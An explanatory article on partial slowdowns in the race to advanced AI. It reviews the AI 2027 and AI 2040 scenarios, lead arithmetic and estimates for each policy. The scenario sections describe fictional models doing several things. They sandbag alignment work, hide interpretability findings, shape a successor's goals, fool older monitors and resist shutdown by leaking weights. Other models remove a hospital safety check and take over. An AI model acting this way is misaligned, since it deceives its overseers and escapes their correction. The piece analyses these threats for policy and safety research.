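# Scenarios of a continued race to advanced AI with partial slowdowns for safety

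## What the race is and what counts as a partial slowdown

The race to advanced AI is the competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI. It is a race because each developer or nation speeds up for fear that another will get there first. "Frontier" refers to the most capable systems at a given time and the companies that build them. In late 2026, three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were close together in the lead, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai were some months behind.

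A partial slowdown slows AI development for safety without ending the race. It may be limited in how long it lasts, how much it slows development, or who takes part. For example, one company might stop training new models for three months, or every company in one country might work at half speed while companies elsewhere continue at full speed.

The safety work in question is mainly work on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, and the possibility of a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control over humanity. The basic argument for slowing down is short. Safety work takes time, writes Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of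 safety*, and developers who lack the time at each stage to make the next stage safe will fail. That holds even if AI systems do most of the alignment research themselves. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

### Why a lead of a few months matters

Analysts usually measure a lead by how long the follower, the nearest competitor behind the leader, would need at its current pace to reach what the leader has now. The figure depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) 93 days behind the leading US models in early December 2026, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. A company may also have had a stronger model in private for some time. A country or company can also lead in compute,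 the computing power used to train and run AI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US lead over China at a few months in research and several years in compute.

A few months matter more to AI developers than to companies in most industries because of the automation of AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. Each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes three possible outcomes. The trend could stall for lack of new ideas, or of chips and energy. AI could do most of the work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results, so that gains compound but human review becomes a bottleneck. Or AI systems could build their successors on their own, with the supply of compute largely setting the pace. Based on its evidence, Anthropic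 thought the second outcome was the most likely and the first was unlikely. Researchers call the period from automated AI development to superintelligence the takeoff.

Suppose, for example, that automation makes research five times as fast, and that the leader automates six months before the follower. In those six months the leader makes thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace, and the follower makes six. Once the follower has automated too, it needs six months to reach the leader's current position, so the lead in time is still six months. But the difference in what the two can do is now five times as large, and a government that fears a rival's cyberattacks or weapons will care about that difference.

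This is one reason developers hesitate to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts the comparison because a developer that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does.

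US politicians of both parties talk about China in similar terms. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on the need to outrace China and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer on the danger of falling behind it. The article rejects the idea of a race that the United States must win whatever the consequences. This objection matters to the race itself because developers and governments speed up in response to what they expect others to do, and those expectations can be wrong.

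### Four ways in which slowdowns differ

**Length.** A slowdown can last for a fixed period or until developers meet some condition. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a conditional scheme, which Lawfare describes in an article on antitrust law. Under their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Work resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds. Nobody can know in advance how long such a pause will last, so its terms matter. Anthropic says a credible pause has to settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Carlsmith warns against picturing one pause after which the race resumes as before, and prefers standards that apply afresh at each new level of capability.

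**Depth** is the share of its normal speed that a developer gives up. A full stop gives up all of it. Pacing gives up part of it, so that capabilities still advance but safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and expects that progress "will still seem fast". Parrack's version lets companies keep deploying AI but holds their research below its maximum speed, for instance with a compute cap, which limits how much compute a developer may use for AI research.

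A compute cap can slow research by less than its size suggests. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not divide easily into parallel tasks. By that ratio, a developer that gave up 70% of its research compute would still work at about half speed. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time, because each improvement in algorithms gets more capability from the remaining compute. Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than compute.

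A single company can slow down immediately, without anyone else's consent. If it is ahead, it can burn its lead, which means using some or all of it for safety work instead of further capability. It can also keep slowing after the lead has run out, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. The remaining companies then pose the same risks as before, though the one that left can still publish safety research for them to use. Anthropic judged that a pause by one company would change who is in front and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

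National regulation can slow all the companies in one country, but competition with other countries remains. Slowing several countries together requires verification, which lets each country check that the others are keeping to an agreed limit. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a country that secretly exceeded the limit could take the lead.

Developers can slow the training of new models, the use of those models inside the company, their release to the public, or the supply of compute for research. The choice matters because companies automate AI research internally, so a developer that withholds a model from customers but gives it to its own researchers mainly slows its sales. A waiting period instead bars the developer from using a new model to develop further models for a set time, but may still allow the developer to sell it.

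The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested an extreme version in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard reasoned that this would, by definition, keep the frontier where it is, but that holds only until another company uses the model to build a better one. The rule would therefore probably help competitors catch up more than it would slow them. Howard himself opposes slowing AI's self-improvement, and offered the rule as one that people who want to slow it should accept.

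The main types of slowdown compare as follows.

| Type | How long | How deep | Who takes part | What slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Months or years | Part of normal speed | One company, one country or several | Research and training, usually not release |
| Burning the lead | At most until the follower catches up | Anything up to a full stop | The leading company or country | Whatever the leader chooses |
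| Halt | Years or indefinitely | Full stop | All major developers, by agreement | All frontier development |

Pacing and burning the lead overlap, since a leader that paces alone burns its lead. A halt does not count as a partial slowdown, because it stops competition at the frontier for as long as the agreement holds.

### A worked example: six months of lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and the follower keeps the same speed whatever the leader does. Capability can be measured in months of progress at that speed, so the follower starts at level 0 and the leader at level 6.

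| | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leader, no slowdown | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Leader, full stop for six months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Leader, half speed for twelve months | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Stopping for six months and running at half speed for twelve both use up the lead. In either case the leader reaches level 12 in month 12 instead of month 6, and every later level six months late. In general, a leader that runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *T* months loses (1 − *s*) × *T* months of lead and delays itself by the same amount.

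The two schedules give safety researchers different models to work on. With the full stop, they spend six months on a level 6 model and then pass through levels 6 to 12 at one level a month. At half speed, they have two months for each level. Averaged over the year, the leader's best model is at level 7.5 with the full stop and level 9 at half speed. If alignment research goes better on models that resemble the dangerous ones, half speed is the better use of the same lead. It also leaves the leader three months ahead at the midpoint, in case it changes its plan. The full stop is safer if the danger begins just above level 6, because a leader at half speed reaches level 7 after two months. The leader could also continue to level 12 and stop there for six months, putting all the extra time into the strongest model. This works only if its staff recognise the dangerous level before they pass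 it.

These results change a great deal if the follower's speed is not fixed, for example because it can copy the leader. It can steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), learn the leader's algorithmic secrets, or distil the model by training its own model on the leader's outputs. Parrack warns that China or another state could use these methods to erase much or all of the US lead overnight. If the follower in the example steals the level 6 model after one month, a leader that stops for the full six months ends up five months behind. A follower that can only copy is much less of a threat. Once it reaches level 6, it has nothing further to copy, so the leader can stop for longer than six months without losing first place.

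Automating AI research also makes a lead hard to judge. A follower may be thirty months behind at its current pace but about to automate its research. With the fivefold speed-up described earlier, it would reach the leader's present position in six months. A leader that planned to use up a thirty-month lead would therefore be overtaken.

Suppose instead that the follower slows too. With the leader at half speed and the follower at three quarters, the gap closes by a quarter of a level each month. The lead then lasts twenty-four months, and the leader's delay doubles from six months to twelve. If both run at half speed, the gap never closes, and the slowdown can go on for as long as both keep to it. As Carlsmith notes, a leader acting alone has only as much time as its lead gives it, which may not be much when everyone is racing.

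### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

No one has yet tried a slowdown during a takeoff, so much of the evidence consists of scenarios. A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could unfold, not necessarily the most likely one. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five widely differing scenarios to inform decisions under deep uncertainty, and a policymaker can check how a given policy would fare in each. A forecast states what someone expects to happen, or how probable they think it is. A recommendation states what someone ought to do. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used scenarios for both purposes. *AI 2027* was a forecast, while *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Lawfare, the group tests a policy by writing out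 in full how it might work in practice, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. This can expose a gap in a plan, but it gives little reason to think that governments will adopt the plan or that it will turn out as well as it does in the scenario.

Other kinds of evidence depend less on one group of authors. In tabletop exercises, people play companies and governments and make choices under pressure. Researchers use game theory to work out when a competitor benefits from slowing down, given what it stands to win or lose, and simulations to calculate how much time a slowdown gains at assumed speeds of research. They can check some of those assumptions against measured leads, compute and research automation. There is also a short record, beginning in 2023, of slowdowns that companies and governments have tried.

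## AI 2027, a written forecast with a race ending and a slowdown ending

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional US company until AI does nearly all of its research, then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company continues at full speed, and AI systems later kill almost all of humanity. In the slowdown ending, the company gives up its most capable model and loses a few months, and people stay in control. People well outside AI research read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

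### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They began with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that period, until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the drafts.

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mainly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI's own contribution to AI research begins to compound, and AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less well grounded from there. It times the takeoff by estimating how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then dividing that time by the speed-up expected from AI. A step that would take people two years takes about a month if AI makes research 25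 times as fast. On this basis, the scenario goes from fully automated coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 considers it plausible that the real takeoff would be up to five times slower or faster.

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the one its authors thought most likely for AI to reach the level of top human experts. Their medians, the dates by which they thought this as likely as not to have happened, ran from 2028 to 2035, according to Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, two of the five authors. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other single year and still put most of the probability on later years.

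AI 2027 developed its two endings in different ways, which limits what a comparison of them can show. The race ending was written first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was written by returning to the same branch point and asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control. This was harder because it required a good outcome from a bad starting position. Since that outcome was chosen in advance, the difference between the endings does not show how much a slowdown improves the odds. The slowdown ending is more useful as a list of what would have to go right.

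### From automated research to a committee vote

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain leads the race. Its US competitors start three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, then narrows the gap after China merges its AI projects and steals the weights of Agent-2, an OpenBrain model. By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind and has 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain has 20%.

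AI 2027 measures automation with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means that one week of research with AI improves algorithms as much as four weeks without it. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and growth in compute for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. It reaches 4 in March 2027, when a model called Agent-3 takes over the coding, then 10 in June and 25 in August.

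In September, OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The company runs 300,000 copies, which together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The staff can barely follow the work. Agent-4 reasons largely in strings of numbers instead of English, so people and older models cannot read its reasoning directly.

Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a few checkable subjects the graders could not tell an honest answer from one that only looked honest. So Agent-4 pursues research progress and influence, and treats its developer's rules as an annoyance. It deliberately does poor work on alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to instill goals in its successor that serve Agent-4.

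The researchers have only indirect evidence of this. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, which is what one would expect if the model had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Their tools for reading its internal activity also detect frequent thoughts of deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But the tools are prone to false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about deception as part of ordinary alignment research. The safety team wants to freeze the model and go back to Agent-3. Management hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

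In October an employee leaks the safety team's memo to the press. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the people making this decision would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

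### The race ending

OpenBrain lightly retrains Agent-4, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. By November Agent-4 has designed Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The company still uses older models as monitors, but they cannot keep up, and Agent-5 helped design the monitoring system.

OpenBrain has another chance to slow down that month. DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's managers ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and the race goes on. OpenBrain had earlier refused to slow down with a two-month lead because it might lose, and the longer lead does not make it more cautious.

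Competition with China also gives officials a reason to put Agent-5 into government and the military. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2029 the US and Chinese AI systems arrange an arms treaty that serves their own goals, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

### What the slowdown consists of, and what it costs

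OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory its copies share, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times the alignment expertise it had. The researchers isolate several earlier versions of the model and question each about the same past work. The versions contradict one another, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the internal workings of AI systems and had hidden the results. This discovery persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down.

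OpenBrain then gives up some speed to build Safer-1, a new model that has to reason in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but its overseers can read its reasoning, so it cannot plot much without being caught.

| Date | OpenBrain's best model in use | Progress multiplier | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 | Two months behind |
| October 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 (Agent-4 had reached 70) | Catching up |
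| December 2027 | Improved Safer-1 | Not stated | Level |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | About that of Agent-4 in October | About level |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | Multiplier of 150 |
| April 2028 | Safer-4, a superintelligence | Not stated | Close behind |

The slowdown therefore lasts about three months, from the shutdown of Agent-4 until Safer-2 matches it. At its slowest, research runs about 70% slower than before, which is still very fast by ordinary standards. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 instead of December 2027, a delay of four months.

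In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its whole lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it "burned their lead", and by December OpenBrain and DeepCent have models of similar capability. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. A leader that works at 20/70 of its normal speed for three months loses about 2.1 months if the follower keeps working at the leader's normal speed. DeepCent is slower than that, but OpenBrain also loses ground by going back to a weaker model.

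OpenBrain recovers first place mainly through compute. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five US companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. US cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% in February. Without these measures, OpenBrain would have ended its slowdown level with DeepCent, which had never stopped.

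The slowdown does not make the follower, DeepCent, any safer either. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. It picks an alignment method that takes little time, and the method fails. The United States then has an aligned superintelligence, while China has a misaligned one. In December, diplomats discuss a mutual slowdown, which China wants badly enough to consider war. They reach no agreement because neither government trusts the verification or wants to be seen giving in.

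OpenBrain also spends the extra time on only one stage of the takeoff. By April 2028 it has a million superhuman AI researchers, and the human alignment team cannot keep up. The test results look good, but AI systems wrote most of the tests. Some staff ask for more time, and OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is too close. Carlsmith's warning against picturing a single pause applies here, because OpenBrain has lost its lead by the time it builds its most dangerous model.

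### What the good outcome needs afterwards

The April 2025 post *Thoughts on AI 2027* objected that the slowdown ending relies on miracles. The ending needs a long series of favourable events. Agent-4 has to leave traces, although *AI 2027* itself calls it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like it. Agent-4 then has to keep doing its assigned tasks while people gather the evidence to shut it down, even though it runs much of the company, including its cybersecurity. Researchers have to find a training method that produces the right goals, which they do in about two months. The heads of the trailing companies have to accept a forced merger without going to court, and China has to refrain from war. Safer-4 has to be as well aligned as its tests suggest, since nobody could correct it afterwards.

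Even then, people have to decide who controls the AI. Safer-4 obeys the Oversight Committee, whose members could use it to take power permanently. In the story they mostly don't interfere in the 2028 election, but AI 2027 considers it just as conceivable that such a committee would keep its power.

Risk compounds over a series of steps like this. If six independent steps each had a 70% chance of going well, all six would go well about 12% of the time. This illustrative figure is probably too low, because the steps are not independent. A company competent enough to catch Agent-4 is more likely to retrain its successor well. There may also be other routes to a good outcome, so one failed step would not necessarily lead to catastrophe.

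An appendix to *AI 2027* had already conceded much of the objection. It says that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and represents muddling through with luck, intense effort and decent people winning power struggles. *AI 2027* does not recommend this ending as a plan to aim for, though it does favor slowing down at the branch point. It presents the ending partly as a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI, which seemed to be aiming for something like it, to write out in similar detail what success would look like. The same team made its own recommendation later in *AI 2040*, which would delay superintelligence to 2040.

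The scenario assumes that OpenBrain moved its models away from reasoning in English in early 2027, which may make the slowdown set back its research more than it would in reality. Much of the drop from 70 to 20 comes from moving back to English. The AI Futures Project thought it possible that the first models to automate AI research would still reason mostly in readable and faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the developer would not have to rebuild its best model to inspect it. Researchers could spend the whole slowdown correcting the problems they found, so they could correct more in the same amount of time.

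### The variant with three close competitors

In *AI 2027*, one US company is so far ahead of the others that a single committee can decide for the whole country. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops that assumption. Two strong US competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. The variant also changes Agent-4's behavior so that it resists when it expects to be shut down.

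A lead of one month leaves little time to spend on safety, and none of the three US companies slows down voluntarily. Elaris comes closest by keeping its models reasoning in text, because it values reliability and finds the alternative hard to monitor. By August this has become too inefficient, and Elaris switches as well, after borrowing NeuroMorph's latest methods for inspecting models. The scenario portrays this as a partial success, since Elaris's new model seems to behave well, but competition has still ended a voluntary safety practice within a few months.

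Close competition also leads the companies to release their models earlier, because each needs customers and investors to pay for more compute. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself, and the public learns of Agent-4 only from a leak. In the variant, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, knowing the risk, and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Several months before the crisis over Agent-4, Congress responds to the deaths by requiring AI companies to submit their frontier models for testing and by paying for safety research.

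It also gives the government an alternative to the dangerous model. After the leak about Agent-4, the President orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's models to test each other. The results are ambiguous but suggest that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders its shutdown. Elaris's model keeps running under strict controls, whereas in *AI 2027* the country has to fall back on an older model and rebuild. The government moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which then uses one fifth of its compute for alignment and control.

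Agent-4's resistance undoes much of this. Before the shutdown, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights and allies itself with DeepCent's model. By early November, weeks after the US government acted, China is ahead for the first time. In *AI 2027* the slowdown leaves OpenBrain level with DeepCent, but in the variant it puts DeepCent ahead, because Agent-4 had already been helping China when the US shut it down. Chinese experts, advised by their own misaligned AI, conclude that the Americans shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance, so the evidence that should have persuaded both countries to slow down persuades only the US.

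The story ends with a treaty that a newly built AI enforces. The treaty limits Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources of space and DeepCent's model to half, and leaves the rest to people. That is better for humanity than the race ending, but competition is only part of the reason. The variant also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI systems more persuasive, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether close competition helps or hurts. The individual steps are more informative. Close competitors make a company less likely to slow down voluntarily, but they reduce what is lost in a government-ordered slowdown if one of them has a safer model.

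### How the forecast has held up

Only the part of *AI 2027* before the branch point has been tested so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on numerical measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They weighted each category of prediction equally because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally instead gives 75%. With more data, they raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

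Most of the descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including the prediction that agents would impress in demonstrations, often fail in practice and be most useful for coding. The project also judged its chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very close. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, where the survey it had chosen showed no change.

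Two errors bear more directly on slowdowns. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the leading US companies were closer together than predicted, with a lead of zero to two months instead of three to nine. And in mid-2026, when the scenario has China merging its AI companies into a national project, the AI Futures Project saw no sign of such a merger. The predicted Chinese lag of six months was close to the seven measured, but in the scenario the merger and the theft of a model cut that lag to two months. If neither happens, US companies that all slowed down together would have more time than OpenBrain had, though the difference would be smaller with the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December 2026. A US company that slowed down alone would have hardly any time before a US rival caught up.

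The forecasters' timelines moved later over 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028. Since August the project's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates are now estimates of when a milestone could arrive in an unrestrained race, and they don't account for the chance that anyone slows down.

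The latest revision was the sharpest. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if these figures are right, AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

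This is consistent with the finding that progress had been slower than predicted. The 70–90% figure averages many measures over more than a year, while the five-month figure concerns only the speed-up from AI at one company in late 2026. That speed-up is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and a true value near the bottom of that range would remove most of the reason for the revision. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that other forecasters also moved their dates earlier after METR's report, but many sceptics remained.

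## AI 2040 and its estimates for five ways the United States could respond

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation. *AI 2040* describes a single course of events up to 2029, when a new US president has to decide what to do about AI, and then branches into five policies. Under Plan D, the United States keeps racing at nearly full speed. Under Plan C, it uses part of its lead to work on safety, and under Plan B, it sabotages Chinese AI to lengthen the lead and gain more time for that work. Plan A slows development under an agreement that the United States and China can each verify, and Plan S halts it.

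*AI 2040* recommends Plan A and devotes most of its 90 pages to it. But the race continues in the short branches for Plans D, C and B, so those branches are more useful for judging partial slowdowns. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated in a supplement how each plan would turn out. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out those estimates and the plot of every branch.

### Testing a policy by writing its story

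*AI 2040* applies scenario scrutiny to the AI Futures Project's own proposal. The project thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test, because their advocates either cannot write a plausible story in which the policy succeeds or discover unpleasant side effects while writing it. It says people seldom try because testing their own policy can embarrass them, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little gain.

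Plan A has a ground rule, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart the United States when it has reason to. (Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the text of *AI 2040*.)

The United States is less wise in the other branches. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that in Plans D, C and B it fails to reach a deal with China because it won't let China verify American compliance. Plan A therefore differs from Plan C both in its policy and in having a president willing to admit Chinese inspectors. A reader can't tell from the stories alone how much each contributes to the better outcome.

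The AI Futures Project also tested its own plan more thoroughly than the alternatives. In the discussion after the launch, one of its authors said that the short branches for plans such as B and S had less detail and ended ambiguously on purpose. The estimates for them are Lifland's judgements, not results of the stories. Séb Krier, who comments on AI policy, objected that a scenario locks in its assumptions and looks more coherent than it should. The project has invited people with other plans to write them up in the same way. According to its *Additional Research for Plan A*, nobody has yet done so publicly in nearly as much depth.

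### Plan D: racing on

Events in *AI 2040* unfold more slowly than in *AI 2027* until 2029. In 2027 and 2028, AI agents disrupt several professions, but people still manage them, and no company has fully automated its coding. AI companies keep growing, and by 2028 the data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget. AI is the biggest issue in that year's presidential election.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the D stands for "do nothing" or "default". The president promises light regulation for the sake of innovation. US companies race each other while they automate AI research, and the government's China policy is to reach superintelligence first. The companies publish long documents about their models and brief officials and auditors, but the project considers this far too little.

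The takeoff lasts about a year. In early 2030 AI automates coding, and research on AI software runs five times as fast as it did in 2026. By the middle of the year AI is better than human researchers, and the speedup over 2026 is 25 times. It reaches 2,000 times by the end of the year and 10,000 times in early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. By then the situation is so close to that of *AI 2027* that *AI 2040* refers readers to that scenario's race ending.

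According to Hamamoto's summary of the supplement, Plan D requires developers to spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. A race in which they spend less would be a "Plan E".

AI 2040 calls Plan D "atrocious" for three reasons. It doesn't expect companies to keep control of AI that improves this fast, although one author puts the chance of losing control at only about 40%. If the companies do keep control, a chief executive or a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator. And other powers, including China, Russia and India, would see the takeoff coming and might go to war to avoid being dominated.

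Even so, all five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely of the plans. Larsen, who led the project, puts it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean at 30%, Ryan Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%.

### Plan C: burning the lead

In Plan C the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments. A coalition that includes Britain, France, India and Japan pushes for an agreement that would prevent a takeoff and let countries like them run their own frontier projects. The talks fail when the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centers.

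The leading US company then reluctantly pauses when it is about to automate its research completely. During the pause, its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies tell the president that they could give a fifth of their compute to safety research and still comfortably outpace China, and they go back to using AI to build better AI.

The project refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what happens next. People stay in control in that ending, but Lifland gives Plan C only a 40% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, so the ending shows one of the better ways the plan could go.

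The fear of losing to China limits how much a government can do under Plan C. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the rules can't delay AI development by more than a few months if the United States is to stay ahead. AI 2040 calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months are not enough for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

Hamamoto explains that the supplement separates two versions of Plan C. In plain Plan C, the leading company slows down for at least a month without any domestic regulation. In Plan C+, regulation slows US companies for at least two months, possibly with help from measures such as export controls on chips. Neither version involves sabotage. The difference matters because a company that slows down alone has to worry about its US competitors as well as China, and at the end of 2025 the leader was at most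 two months ahead of its nearest US rival.

### Plan B: sabotage China and spend the longer lead

Plan B is to gain time by slowing the follower. The president announces a US-led coalition. Countries that join and accept its rules get access to frontier AI, and the rest become adversaries. The government merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the major US companies into one project under the president's ultimate control.

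Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is keeping to its own rules, and they get no satisfactory answer. Each side fears that the other will build advanced AI first. They begin with cyberattacks and move on to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war, and the branch leaves the outcome open.

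Hamamoto estimates that sabotage through cyberattacks and interference with supply chains would make the takeoff about two years long, and that physical attacks would make it about three. Sabotage lets the leader stop for longer, but the leader benefits only if it does stop.

The project's main worry about Plan B is that politicians could easily carry out the sabotage and leave out the slowdown. The United States would then have the short takeoff of Plan D, more concentrated power and an early conflict with China. In the project's view, even a well-executed Plan B would be much worse than Plan A or Plan S because the risk of war is so high.

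### Plans A and S: an agreement with China

In Plan A, the president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement depends on verification. In Alexander's description, they first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. Next, they find the existing chips using customer records, helped by the fact that large data centers are hard to hide. Finally, they move the chips into licensed data centers that both sides can audit with monitoring equipment. Alexander estimates the equipment would take one or two years to develop.

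In the first year, all new training stops while companies continue to serve customers with existing models. By the end of that year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Alexander puts the share of existing chips they could trace at 98.5%.

Research resumes in the open in 2030, so companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, developers stop increasing its capabilities and work on alignment. They continue toward superintelligence in 2040.

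The world has much more compute by then. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the agreement collapsed, a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and so go faster than the race the agreement had stopped. Under Plan A, the United States therefore builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. A country that broke the agreement would lose its new compute, because its rival could seize or destroy those data centers without attacking the country's own territory.

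Plan S uses much of the same verification to enforce a halt. Companies keep running their existing models, but the agreement bans large training runs and research into better algorithms. The project says Plan S might be better than Plan A, but it recommends Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade and to produce less progress on alignment.

### The estimates

Lifland assumes that the government or the companies attempt each plan starting in early 2029. His figures are medians over good and bad ways of carrying it out. The takeoff column covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over if it were misaligned. The last column gives the range of estimates from the five authors who judged how likely each plan is to happen. Hamamoto reports all these figures from the supplement.

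| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: race on | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| C: leader burns part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| B: sabotage China | About 2 years (cyber) or 3 years (physical) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
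| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
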